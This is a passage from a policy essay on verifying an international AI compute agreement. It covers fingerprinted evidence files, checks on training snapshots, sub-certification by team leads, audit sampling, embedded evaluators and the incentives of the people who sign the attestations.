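- The questions as the signer sent them, and each reply in the sender's own words with the date it arrived.
- The exact version of every record the signer read from the review list. "Cluster job records, exported 10 October" identifies a version. "The job log" does not, because administrators can correct a live log afterwards.
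- Every warning sign and how the signer resolved it. If one team lead reports lending 2,000 chips and nobody reports borrowing them, the entry states when the signer noticed, whom the signer asked, and which record settled the matter.
- Each draft of the exception schedule, with the name of anyone who asked for a change.
- The signer's reasons for stopping, including the calculation of unexplained work.

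The drafts may be the most revealing evidence. Suppose the draft of 28 October lists missing job records for 2,400 chips, and the version signed on 5 November does not. The administrators may have recovered the records, or the chief executive may have asked for a schedule that listed fewer problems. An inspector who has both versions can see the change and ask why it was made.

The signer should make each entry within two working days, because someone who writes up the whole inquiry the night before signing can make a careless search look careful.

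### Six years of evidence from defence contractors

The most technical precedent for such a file is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US programme for defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The rule, as it stood in the eCFR in June 2026, requires each company to have an "affirming official", a senior representative responsible for compliance. After every assessment, and every year after that, the official affirms that the company has implemented the security requirements and will maintain them. The rule does not provide for a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge". The company must keep the evidence behind its assessment for six years.

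If an outside firm carries out the assessment, the company must also record a digital fingerprint of each evidence file, so that anyone can later detect a change. The *CMMC Artifact Hashing Tool User Guide* (2024), from the Pentagon's technology office (DoD CIO), explains that the files may contain proprietary information, so the assessors leave them with the company and take only the fingerprints.

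Outside assessments are now on hold. The programme's first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025, and the second was due a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase and kept the first. Contractors that hold the more sensitive information still assess themselves against 110 requirements every three years and affirm compliance annually. They must also keep their evidence for six years, but self-assessments don't require fingerprints of it, so the fingerprint requirement mostly doesn't apply for now.

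The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, as reported in Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Cost was a main reason for the suspension. The Small Business Administration, which welcomed the pause, estimated the cost for a small firm at up to about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). If those figures are right, about two thirds of the expense remains without the outside assessment. Cost would matter less in an AI agreement, which would cover a few developers that spend billions. But the shortage of qualified assessors, which the department also gave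 as a reason, could easily recur.

The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argues that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry and that nothing can replace outside verification. The Cyber AB accredits CMMC's outside assessors, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

An AI agreement could copy the six-year period. A developer that stayed under the ceiling on unexplained work would need more than ten quarters to finish a banned run, so records from the first quarter must be kept well past the last quarter. Keeping them for six years would leave more than three years after the run ended to discover it.

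The contents of the file would have to differ, however. CMMC evidence shows whether a company's security measures exist, and an official could affirm compliance without having opened any of it. Assessors also reject drafts and working papers, which makes sense when they are checking whether a company has an approved policy, but an inspector who wants to know what a signer knew needs the drafts.

### How a fingerprint works

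A hash function is a published calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash or fingerprint. The CMMC tool uses SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a file from its fingerprint if the file's contents are hard to guess.

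For a small example, take a team lead's answer to the question of how many chips the team lent. If the answer is a file containing only the character 0, its fingerprint begins 5feceb66. If somebody later changes the 0 to a 1, the fingerprint begins 6b86b273. The developer and the verifying body would use this as follows:

1. On signing day, the developer calculates a fingerprint for every item in the evidence file.
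2. The developer puts the fingerprints in a numbered list and sends it to the verifying body, which records the date. The items themselves stay at the developer.
3. If inspectors open the file three years later, they calculate the fingerprints again and compare them with the list. A mismatch means that the item is not the one the developer had on signing day.

The developer should add a long random string to each item before taking its fingerprint, and store the string with the item. Otherwise, an inspector who held the fingerprint of a one-character answer could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. The list should use numbers instead of titles, since a title can reveal a project or a customer. Each number should have only one fingerprint, or the developer could submit fingerprints for two versions of an answer and later produce the more convenient one. Saving a document again can alter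 hidden data and change its fingerprint, so the stored copies should be read-only.

A fingerprint lodged on signing day shows only that the item existed by then, not when somebody wrote it. Lodging weekly lists of fingerprints during the inquiry would make it much harder to invent a month of correspondence at the end. Published attacks that find two files with the same fingerprint reach only 38 of SHA-256's 64 steps. But attacks improve, and the files have to stay trustworthy for years, so the verifying body should be able to demand new fingerprints from a newer function.

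The main limit of a fingerprint is that it proves a record is unchanged, not that it was true or complete. In the DoD CIO guide's worked example, a company fingerprints four evidence files. Three of them, named as its policies, a network diagram and its security plan, have the same fingerprint, the one SHA-256 gives for an empty file. These are presumably placeholders, but a real company could lodge fingerprints of blank documents, and if it added random strings to them, nobody could tell from the list. Somebody still has to read the files and compare them with outside evidence such as the electricity bill.

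### Fingerprints of a training run

Fingerprints can also preserve a record of a training run. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the training against them. In Scher and Thiergart's description, each chip would store a fingerprint of its part of the model or send the full weights to outside storage. The developer would hand over a transcript of the training, including the data and settings, and inspectors would re-run short segments to see whether they produced the claimed results. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that logging by individual chips was one to five years away.

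Since then, researchers have tested parts of this on small models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that runs training jobs for engineers and, as it runs them, records signed fingerprints that let a verifier detect tampering with the stored files. The prototype handles only certain tasks on tables and images.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with random re-runs. The trainer submits a single fingerprint covering all the snapshots from one pass through the data. A random draw selects the segments to check only after the fingerprint is submitted, so the trainer cannot prepare for it. The trainer keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The verifier re-runs each selected segment from its first snapshot and checks that the result matches the recorded one, apart from small rounding differences.

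If a trainer invented a share *s* of the segments and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one invented segment is at least:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% invented, the verifier needs to check 29 segments, or 299 if only 1% is invented. The tests roughly matched the formula, and the full system rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. The system also included statistical checks, but only re-running caught invented runs that replayed genuine statistics.

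The largest models tested had about 500,000 weights, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trained a reference copy. A verifying body could hardly train such a copy for a run near 10²⁶ operations.

The re-runs alone look more feasible. Suppose a licensed run of 10²⁶ operations has 10,000 segments of 10²² each. On 40,000 chips, it would save a snapshot about every ten minutes. Re-running 29 segments takes 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or about five days on 1,700 chips. Storage is harder. At 12 bytes per weight, a full snapshot of a 405-billion-weight model takes about 5 terabytes, and 10,000 snapshots take nearly 50,000 terabytes. If the verifying body makes its draw every week, the developer needs to hold only about a tenth of that at a time.

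It is uncertain whether the method would stop a skilled forger. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that a cheat could fool an earlier re-run scheme for less than the cost of honest training. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem. Re-runs also test only the training a developer declares. A secret run would have no lodged snapshots, so inspectors would have to find it by looking for unexplained chip time.

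For now, the evidence file should include fingerprints of snapshots from large declared runs, but the verifying body should treat them only as supporting evidence. Developers already save snapshots to recover from crashes, so most of the extra work is lodging the fingerprints and storing the selected segments.

### Secrets, lawyers and frank employees

Much of the file need not expose trade secrets, though developers will object that it does. An inspector can check whether the signer followed up on a missing reply without learning how the model works, and the developer can cover any design details on the page. If a dispute is about the training itself, the two sides can re-run segments of it on machines that both have secured. State secrets are harder to protect this way, because a military customer's name or a project's existence may itself be secret. Inspectors with security clearance could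 read those entries, although some national secrecy laws would forbid even that.

A developer could evade the duty by having its lawyers send the questions and then withholding the answers under legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The agreement should require signers to send the questions personally and bar claims of privilege over any item it requires. Signers could still take private advice about their own legal position, but a signer who stopped the inquiry because a lawyer said it was safe should have to produce that advice.

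The objection about employees is more troubling. A team lead who writes "my manager told me not to log these jobs" has created a lasting record that the manager may one day read. Replacing names with codes helps hide the author from outsiders, but a colleague can often recognise the author from the job described. The agreement should therefore forbid the developer from using the file to discipline people for their answers, and let each employee keep a fingerprinted copy of their own. Those copies would also show if a signer had softened a reply. Some employees will still be afraid to answer frankly and will need a way to reach the verifying body directly. These protections may all fail in a country whose government is behind the violation.

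People may also write less down. A signer who expects inspectors to read the file has a reason to discuss awkward matters by phone. Suppose a frank note about a warning sign adds a 20% chance that the signer will lose 40 units, an expected loss of 8. If the verifying body would notice a missing note one time in ten, the penalty for leaving it out must exceed 80 units to deter the omission. The agreement can lower that figure by counting a recorded and properly investigated warning in the signer's favour. It should also require a note of any conversation about a warning sign. No rule will capture every informal hint, but fixed questions and required totals make omissions harder than a general duty to "keep adequate records" does.

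### Three levels of access

The verifying body does not need to read every file. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include interviews and audits of documents and training transcripts among the possible inspections of developers. The paper warns that countries may see on-site inspections as intrusive, especially where distrust is high. Access could therefore increase with the reason for concern:

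| Access | When | What the verifying body receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Every quarter | The numbered list, along with the signed statement and exception schedule |
| On-site reading | For a random 10% of files, and for any exception still open after one quarter | The file, with codes for names and design details covered; inspectors take no copies |
| Full disclosure | After a trigger | Copies of the complete file, the names, and the selected training snapshots for re-running on trusted machines |

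The verifying body should choose the random files only after it has received the fingerprints. A developer then has to prepare every file as if inspectors will read it, and gains little by delaying a visit in order to improve a file.

The triggers for full disclosure should be specific enough that neither side can argue about them for months. They should include a missing or altered item, a refusal to admit inspectors, a running total of more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations that the developer cannot explain, and outside evidence of a banned run. A rival state could use the last trigger as a pretext to demand secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, and the same safeguard would suit disclosure based on outside evidence.

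### The evidence clause for the invented developer

The head of compute would add this to the quarterly statement:

> I have put every item the agreement requires into the evidence file, apart from any omission listed in the exception schedule. The developer has sent the fingerprints of those items to the verifying body.

The agreement would add these terms:

The evidence file must contain the questions and answers, the version of each record reviewed, every warning sign and how it was resolved, all drafts of the exception schedule, and the reasons for stopping the inquiry. The signer must record each event within two working days. The developer must keep the file for six years after signing, or until any investigation ends if that is later, and must let a former signer consult it. Every week during the inquiry and on signing day, the developer must send the verifying body a numbered list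 with one fingerprint for each item. For every declared run above 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also lodge fingerprints of training snapshots at the agreed intervals and keep the segments that the verifying body selects. Inspectors may read a random sample of files on site, and any file connected with an exception that remains open. They may obtain the complete file if an item is missing or altered, if the developer refuses an inspection or cannot explain a running total above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or if the required number of parties accepts outside evidence of a banned run. A developer that fails to produce an item matching its fingerprint is in breach, and so is the signer if he or she altered, removed or withheld the item. Nobody may claim legal privilege over a required item. The developer may not punish an employee for an honest answer, and each employee may keep a copy of their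 own answers for the verifying body.

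## Statements by subordinates and how to audit them

The evidence file cannot show whether a team lead's answer was true. If the leads sign their answers, they become sub-certifiers and have something to lose by misreporting. But their signatures add little assurance if the statements contain no claims or nobody checks them.

### How a chain loses the fact

Suppose an engineer starts a large training job, assuming that the developer has a licence for it, and tells the team lead that the job is licensed "as far as I know". The team lead then signs a statement that, based on the engineers' reports, he or she is not aware of any unlicensed run. The head of compute receives 60 such statements and signs another saying that, to his or her knowledge, there was no unlicensed run. If the developer has no licence, all three have still told the truth. None of them stated that a licence exists, although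 any of them could have checked in a minute.

Doubts also get lost on the way up. If each person passes on a doubt four times out of five, a doubt that goes through three people reaches the signer only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the chain of reporting should be short. At the invented developer, it needs only one link, from the team lead who assigned the chips to the head of compute.

The form can ban qualifiers such as "to the best of my knowledge" if it asks team leads only about things they know. A team lead could reasonably object to stating flatly that no unlicensed job ran on the team's chips, because an engineer might have started one at night. The form can instead ask the team lead to list the jobs he or she approved, and to certify having compared that list with the scheduling software's record and written down every difference. The engineer's job would appear as a difference,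 so the team lead could safely sign without a qualifier. The software's administrators would sign separately that they had not altered the record or switched off the logging.

### The forms that companies already collect

American companies have used sub-certification for more than twenty years. Many chief executives and finance chiefs ask subordinates to sign certifications before certifying the accounts themselves under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require this, as Lynn (2022) notes in *One More Anniversary*.

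The best recent figures are in EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026). The accounting firm and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers, surveyed 102 companies in late 2025. All but one were publicly traded. They reported that:

- 92% collect sub-certifications every quarter. The most common number of signers is 11 to 20 (31% of companies), but a quarter of companies have 51 or more.
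- 71% collect them from top executives other than the two who certify the accounts, and 66% from senior vice presidents. Only 37% ask the people who run particular activities, and 9% ask managers.
- 68% send everybody the same form.
- About three quarters chase a late form informally, while 14% automatically refer it to the next level of management.
- 44% have no formal process for teaching new sub-certifiers what they are signing. Only 3% have mandatory recurring training.

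The number of signers may be growing. In an earlier survey of about 100 of the Society's members, which Morrison (2018) summarised in *Benchmarking*, 19% of companies had 50 or more signers. Both samples are small, so chance could explain the difference.

Many companies told EY that their sub-certifications had rarely or never revealed a concern. That could mean their accounts were sound or that the forms don't catch much. One respondent said the process prompts conversations and edits to draft disclosures, which a count of formal concerns would miss. But about a third of companies have no formal process for vetting concerns, so some of them probably don't expect any.

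Lawyers who advise on these forms have long criticised them. Stephen Poss of Goodwin Procter told Compliance Week that some executives think sub-certifications are all they need before signing, and warned that these "are not a substitute for diligence and knowledge". Another lawyer, Chris Hall, criticised the common practice of copying the chief executive's certification for subordinates to sign. At the invented developer, each team lead given a copied form would have to state whether a banned run took place anywhere in the organisation. They couldn't know this, so they would all want a qualifier. A form about one team's chips is easier to answer and check.

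Lynn explains that written confirmation from subordinates that everything was in order makes it harder for prosecutors to prove that an executive knowingly signed a false certification. This is fair to an executive who had no reason to doubt the subordinates, but one with strong suspicions could collect 60 signatures to gain the same protection. An AI agreement should therefore deny this defence to a signer who had reason to doubt a statement or never compared it with the records.

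### What signing does to the signer and to colleagues

A superior's signature may discourage subordinates from reporting fraud. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment in which each participant was given one version of a case where a superior had committed fraud. In some versions, the superior had also signed a sub-certification that there was no fraud. The researchers separately varied whether the fraud was discovered before or after the company filed its accounts with the SEC.

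Participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, and were less willing to report it, when the superior had signed. The reduced sense of responsibility partly explained the reduced willingness. The timing of the discovery made no difference.

The experiment measured what people said they would do in an imagined case. Real employees face retaliation, and some are angry enough to report anyway, so the size of the effect at an AI developer is unknown. Even a small effect would matter, because an AI agreement would also depend on whistleblowers. An engineer who watches a team lead sign a false job list may decide that the false list is now the team lead's responsibility. The explanation for the effect suggests that it would help if auditors questioned engineers directly, because each engineer would then be responsible for his or her own answer, but the experiment did not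 test this.

Signing seems to improve the signer's conduct, at least when nobody is checking. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Self-Certification Fosters Employee Honesty* (2016) describes experiments by Nicole Ang and Mandy Cheng in which graduate business students played managers with failing projects. Ending a project was better for the company but embarrassing for the manager. In the main experiment, with 103 participants, 53% of those who initialled a form accepting responsibility ended the project, compared with about 29% of those who only ticked a box. The participants knew nobody would review their decisions.

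In a second experiment with 49 other participants, internal auditors had a 5% chance of reviewing each decision, and the signature no longer helped. Ang and Cheng concluded that formal monitoring can overwhelm an appeal to conscience, and they advised companies not to simply add signatures to existing monitoring.

An AI agreement cannot take that advice, because the people with most to hide would benefit most from being trusted. The second experiment was also small, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The more useful finding is that 14 of the 15 signers who had kept a failing project going did so again when they had to decide a year later in the story. People who have signed one false statement may feel committed to it and sign the next. Auditors should therefore check new team leads early, and they will often get several chances to catch an old lie.

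### Diamonds sold on a supplier's guarantee

The diamond trade has the best-known international chain of such statements. Since 2003, governments in the Kimberley Process have certified exports of rough diamonds to keep out stones that rebel groups sell to pay for wars. The World Diamond Council, a trade body, added a system of warranties to cover the stones as dealers trade, cut and polish them. Each seller guaranteed on the invoice that the diamonds were conflict free, "based on personal knowledge and/or written guarantees provided by the supplier".

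A dealer who did not know where a stone came from could honestly give this guarantee by relying on the previous seller's invoice, and that seller could have relied on the invoice before it. After several sales, everyone in the chain had guaranteed the stone, and perhaps only the first seller had known anything about the mine.

Once a year, each diamond company's own auditor was supposed to compare the warranties the company had received with those it had issued. This comparison can reveal a missing invoice, but not a false guarantee from the first seller, because all the later paperwork agrees with it. Global Witness and Amnesty International, which both campaigned against conflict diamonds, criticised the trade for policing itself without independent checks. Global Witness left the Kimberley Process in 2011 over the scheme's wider failures.

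In 2018 the Council approved a revised warranty that omits the phrase about personal knowledge. The seller instead confirms that it follows the Council's guidelines, which also cover human rights, working conditions and money laundering. This removes the easiest excuse, which was not knowing. However, companies assess their own compliance, so the weakness that the campaigners complained about largely remains.

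An auditor can check a team lead's statement about a training job against entries in the scheduling software, electricity use and the stored model, instead of against another statement. This makes computing work easier to trace than diamonds, whose paperwork may be the only evidence of their origin once a dealer mixes stones from several mines.

### How many statements to check

Suppose that 3 of the 60 team leads sign false statements and auditors choose *n* of the 60 at random. The chance that they choose none of the three is:

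(60 − n)(59 − n)(58 − n) / (60 × 59 × 58)

If they check ten, this comes to about 57%, so they have a 43% chance of choosing at least one false statement. The audit may still fail to expose it, because a team lead may have forged the records too. The last column of the table assumes that an audit exposes a false statement half the time.

| Statements checked | Chance of choosing at least one false statement | Chance of exposing at least one, if audits work half the time |
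|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 23% |
| 20 | 71% | 42% |
| 38 | 95% | 68% |
| 60 | 100% | 88% |

Ten audits that always catch a lie are as good as twenty that catch one half the time. If audits work only half the time, even checking everybody leaves a one-in-eight chance of missing all three lies. A verifying body with a fixed budget should first make sure that each audit goes beyond the job records, and only then decide how many it can afford. An auditor who checks the power readings, opens a few of the stored models and talks to two engineers is much more likely to catch a lie than one who reads only the job log.

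The chance of checking a false statement also rises with the number of people who lie. In the original example, twenty team leads lent chips to a pooled run. If all twenty signed false statements, checking seven of the 60 statements would give a 95% chance of including at least one false one. A developer that wants to cheat therefore has to involve as few team leads as possible.

But if only three team leads hide a run, each must contribute many chips. A banned run takes about 32% of the fleet's work for a quarter, so the three would need about 32,000 chips between them to finish within that quarter, more than six times as many as three average teams have. If auditors always check every team with more than 5,000 chips, any three team leads who escape that check have at most 15,000 chips between them and would not finish until the third quarter.

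### Choosing whom to check

Auditors can improve on a random draw if they have some idea of who might be lying. Warning signs include late answers, job totals that do not match the records, large loans of chips and a lot of computing for the developer's own staff. Suppose these signs put 15 team leads in a high-risk group, and 2 of the 3 liars are among them. The auditors still check 20 people, and an audit of a liar still exposes the lie half the time.

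| Whom the auditors check | Chance of exposing a lie if 2 of the 3 liars are in the high-risk group | Chance if none of them is |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 42% | 42% |
| All 15 in the high-risk group and 5 others | 76% | 16% |
| 10 from the high-risk group and 10 others | 61% | 30% |

The last column shows the results if the liars know the warning signs and avoid them. Concentrating on the high-risk group then works much worse than drawing names at random. The even split gives up some of the possible gain to protect against this. The verifying body should also keep some of its criteria secret and change them from time to time.

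Repeating the audits helps more than either method. If the same three team leads lie every quarter and auditors draw 20 new names at random each time, the chance of exposing at least one lie rises from 42% in the first quarter to 89% after four quarters and 96% after six. This calculation assumes that the audits are independent. If every auditor accepts the same forged log, repeating the audit adds little, so auditors should vary the evidence they examine.

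An individual team lead faces a lower risk. With 20 names drawn at random and audits that catch a lie half the time, any one liar has a one-in-six chance of exposure each quarter, or about 52% over a year. A lie worth 10 units to the team lead therefore needs a penalty above 60 units to deter it in a single quarter.

### Who should do the checking

Internal auditors know the developer's systems best and cost the least, but they work for the organisation they would be checking. In EY's survey, 59% of companies collect sub-certifications from their internal audit departments, so these auditors are often part of the chain themselves. They can organise the records and correct honest mistakes, but the agreement should not count their work as the audit.

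A licensed outside firm has its own reputation and licence to protect. In September 2026, California created a framework for organisations that assess AI models and a state register of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The governor's office calls these the first US standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The register does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Parties to an agreement that took effect before then might have few qualified firms to choose from.

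The verifying body's own inspectors would be the most independent auditors, but they would know the least about how a particular developer works, and the developer's government might suspect them of spying. They are better suited to choosing the sample and checking other people's audits than to spending weeks inside every data centre.

The remaining candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants the law to require all frontier AI companies to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access". In early December 2026 California lawmakers introduced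 the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside AI companies. The bill would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and more of the development process.

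Embedded evaluators are well suited to auditing these statements because they can notice things that nobody writes down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them observing models during training, following decisions and speaking directly to employees. An evaluator who has lunch with the engineers may hear about a 40,000-chip run months before any statement is due. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. The proposal concerns claims that a model will not covertly work against its developer, but a team lead's list of jobs is even easier to test.

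The first arrangements of this kind also have problems that an AI agreement would need to solve. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. In October 2026 the company also began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of the company's conditions for evaluators, listed in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that they hold no equity in it.

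Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last point is the most serious for a treaty, because an evaluator who can lose access for reporting a breach has much the same problem as a team lead who can lose a job for it.

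An auditor may see evidence that it cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding evidence from the public, but the verifying body would need to see an unredacted copy, even if only on the developer's premises.

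Companies may also give less access than they voluntarily promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not fulfil the pledge. An AI agreement should therefore list the systems and people that evaluators can reach, instead of promising "employee-like" access.

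### When the manufacturer's employees work for the regulator

American aviation has a longer record of employees checking their own company's work. Amodei has proposed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for overseeing AI, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to examine and approve designs on its behalf, instead of inspecting every part of a new aircraft itself. These employees know the aircraft better than a government inspector could, but their salaries come from the company whose designs they approve.

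In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, after two of the planes had crashed and killed 346 people. The committee obtained an internal survey that Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

One episode in the committee's report resembles the narrow reading of "training run" in the original example. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that regulators would demand more certification work and pilot training if they saw MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, as a new function. The staff proposed using the name only inside the company and describing the software to outsiders as part of an existing system. An authorised employee agreed. MCAS later played a central part in both crashes.

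The survey recorded only perceptions, people under pressure may have been more likely to respond, and there is no comparable figure for inspectors on the government's payroll. Commercial flying also became very safe during decades when the FAA delegated much of its work, so delegation can evidently produce competent checks most of the time. It is least reliable when an honest answer would delay an important product, as an honest answer about a banned training run would.

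Congress responded in 2020 with a law that penalises managers for interfering with authorised employees and protects those employees' direct contact with the FAA. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. Direct contact with the regulator therefore helps, but employees may not use it if their manager still sets their pay.

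For the invented developer, the verifying body should choose which statements to audit, and embedded evaluators should do most of the auditing. The evaluators should be paid from a fund to which all covered developers contribute, and only the verifying body should be able to remove them. Evaluators who spend years at one developer will make friends there, so they should move on after two years. Each quarter, a licensed firm or the verifying body's inspectors should repeat two of the evaluators' audits without knowing the original results.

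### The sub-certification clause for the invented developer

Each team lead would sign this statement and send it to the head of compute:

> The attached list shows every job I approved on my team's chips this quarter, the operations each job used, and every chip my team lent or borrowed. I have compared the list with the scheduling software's record for those chips. I have listed below every difference and all work I cannot describe. Nobody has pressed me to change or leave out anything.

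The head of compute would add this to the quarterly statement:

> I have received a signed statement from everyone the agreement requires to give one, and I have compared each statement with the developer's records. The exception schedule lists every missing statement and every statement I have reason to doubt.

The agreement would add these terms:

Everyone who can assign the developer's chips must sign the team lead's statement for the chips they control. The scheduling software's administrators must sign that they have listed every change they made to its records or logging. No one may add words that limit a statement to knowledge, belief or what others reported. A sub-certifier who is unsure must list the particular doubt, and the signer must treat a statement with an added qualifier as a missing answer. A sub-certification does not protect a signer who had reason to doubt it or did not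 compare it with the records. After the developer has lodged fingerprints of the signed statements, the verifying body must select at least 20 for audit, including every team with more than 5,000 chips and at least ten names drawn at random from the rest. The auditor must compare each selected statement with the job records, power readings and stored models, and must question at least two members of the team in private. The verifying body appoints, pays and removes the auditors, and the developer may not withhold or redact any evidence the auditors need to show that body. Every sub-certifier and team member may contact the auditor directly without telling the developer. The ban on punishing honest answers also covers signed statements and contact with the auditor, and applies to decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal.

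## How strict attestations can drive off honest signers

Every clause so far makes it harder for the head of compute to avoid knowing about a violation, but also gives an honest person another reason to turn down the job. Even a careful inquiry will sometimes miss a run that colleagues have hidden well. If the agreement punishes the signer whenever the attestation is false, it will punish some people who did everything it required.

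### What a careful signer stands to lose

Suppose, as before, that there is a 5% chance each quarter of a banned run that nobody has reported. The earlier cost example assumed that asking always uncovers the run. Now let a careful inquiry miss one run in five, and let the verifying body later discover half of the runs that the signer missed. If the signer then loses 100 units however careful he or she was, the average cost per quarter is:

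0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5

The 0.5 is small compared with the burden of the inquiry itself, which is 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 2.6, but it averages many quarters in which nothing happens with a few that end a career. Over five years of quarterly statements, a careful signer has about a 9.5% chance of being punished at least once for a run that a proper search missed. Many people would want much higher pay to accept that risk, and some would refuse at any salary if the penalty included prison.

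A safe harbour, a rule that protects a signer who took specified steps in good faith, removes most of the risk. If the verifying body wrongly refuses protection in one deserving case out of 20, the average loss falls to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the chance of an undeserved penalty over five years falls to about 0.5%.

Without this protection, the post tends to go to somebody who worries less. Suppose a careless candidate never intends to ask questions and thinks the verifying body will discover only one hidden run in 50. This candidate puts the cost of signing at 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.1, while a careful candidate puts it at 2.6 + 0.5 = 3.1. If the developer offers 1 unit of extra pay, only the careless candidate accepts. That candidate has underestimated the cost, which is 2.5 at the true rate of discovery, and a developer with something to hide would be content to appoint him or her.

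When honest people refuse to sign out of fear, it also becomes harder to identify those who refuse because they know of a breach. Suppose 5% of the people asked to sign know of a breach, and all of them refuse. If nobody else refuses, everyone who refuses knows of a breach. If one in ten of the others also refuses out of fear, only about a third of those who refuse know of a breach, and inspectors make most of their follow-up visits to people who don't.

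Other honest signers will stay and sign, but protect themselves by listing as exceptions every doubt a lawyer can think of. The rule that vague exceptions have no effect limits this, but a nervous signer can still list many precise ones.

### Why vague duties make it worse

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed how people respond when they cannot tell exactly what the law requires. Uncertainty makes carelessness more attractive, because a careless person might escape punishment. But a little extra care also lowers the chance of punishment, so a cautious person may take more care than the law intended. Which effect is stronger depends on how uncertain the standard is.

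The head of compute's inquiry can illustrate both. Suppose each day of inquiry costs 0.25 units and the agreement's drafters had four days in mind. The verifying body audits 10% of signers, and those whose inquiry it judges inadequate lose 60 units. Under a clear rule, four days always pass and anything less fails. Under a slightly vague rule, the chance of failing is 95% after two days, 50% after four, 5% after six and zero after eight. Under a very vague rule, auditors disagree so much that the chance falls only from 55% after two days to 50%, 45% and 40%. Leaving aside the cost of finding a run, the signer's average costs are:

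| Days of inquiry | Clear rule | Slightly vague rule | Very vague rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

On average, a signer loses least by working four days under the clear rule, six under the slightly vague rule, and two under the very vague rule, where more work hardly improves the signer's chances. Quadrupling the penalty would push signers to work eight days under either vague rule. But under the very vague rule, a signer who worked all eight days would still face an average loss of 11.6, enough to make a sensible person look for another job.

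Signers and developers may therefore prefer a demanding rule to an unclear one. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain that more uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove of what a firm has done, while exceeding the requirement by a wide margin brings the firm no benefit. They are not surprised that large, well-advised companies accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance* similarly concludes that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions. It adds that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond by clarifying the law. Both works are theoretical, but they suggest that a long list of definite steps may deter honest signers less than a requirement to make "reasonable inquiry".

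### California's perjury clause

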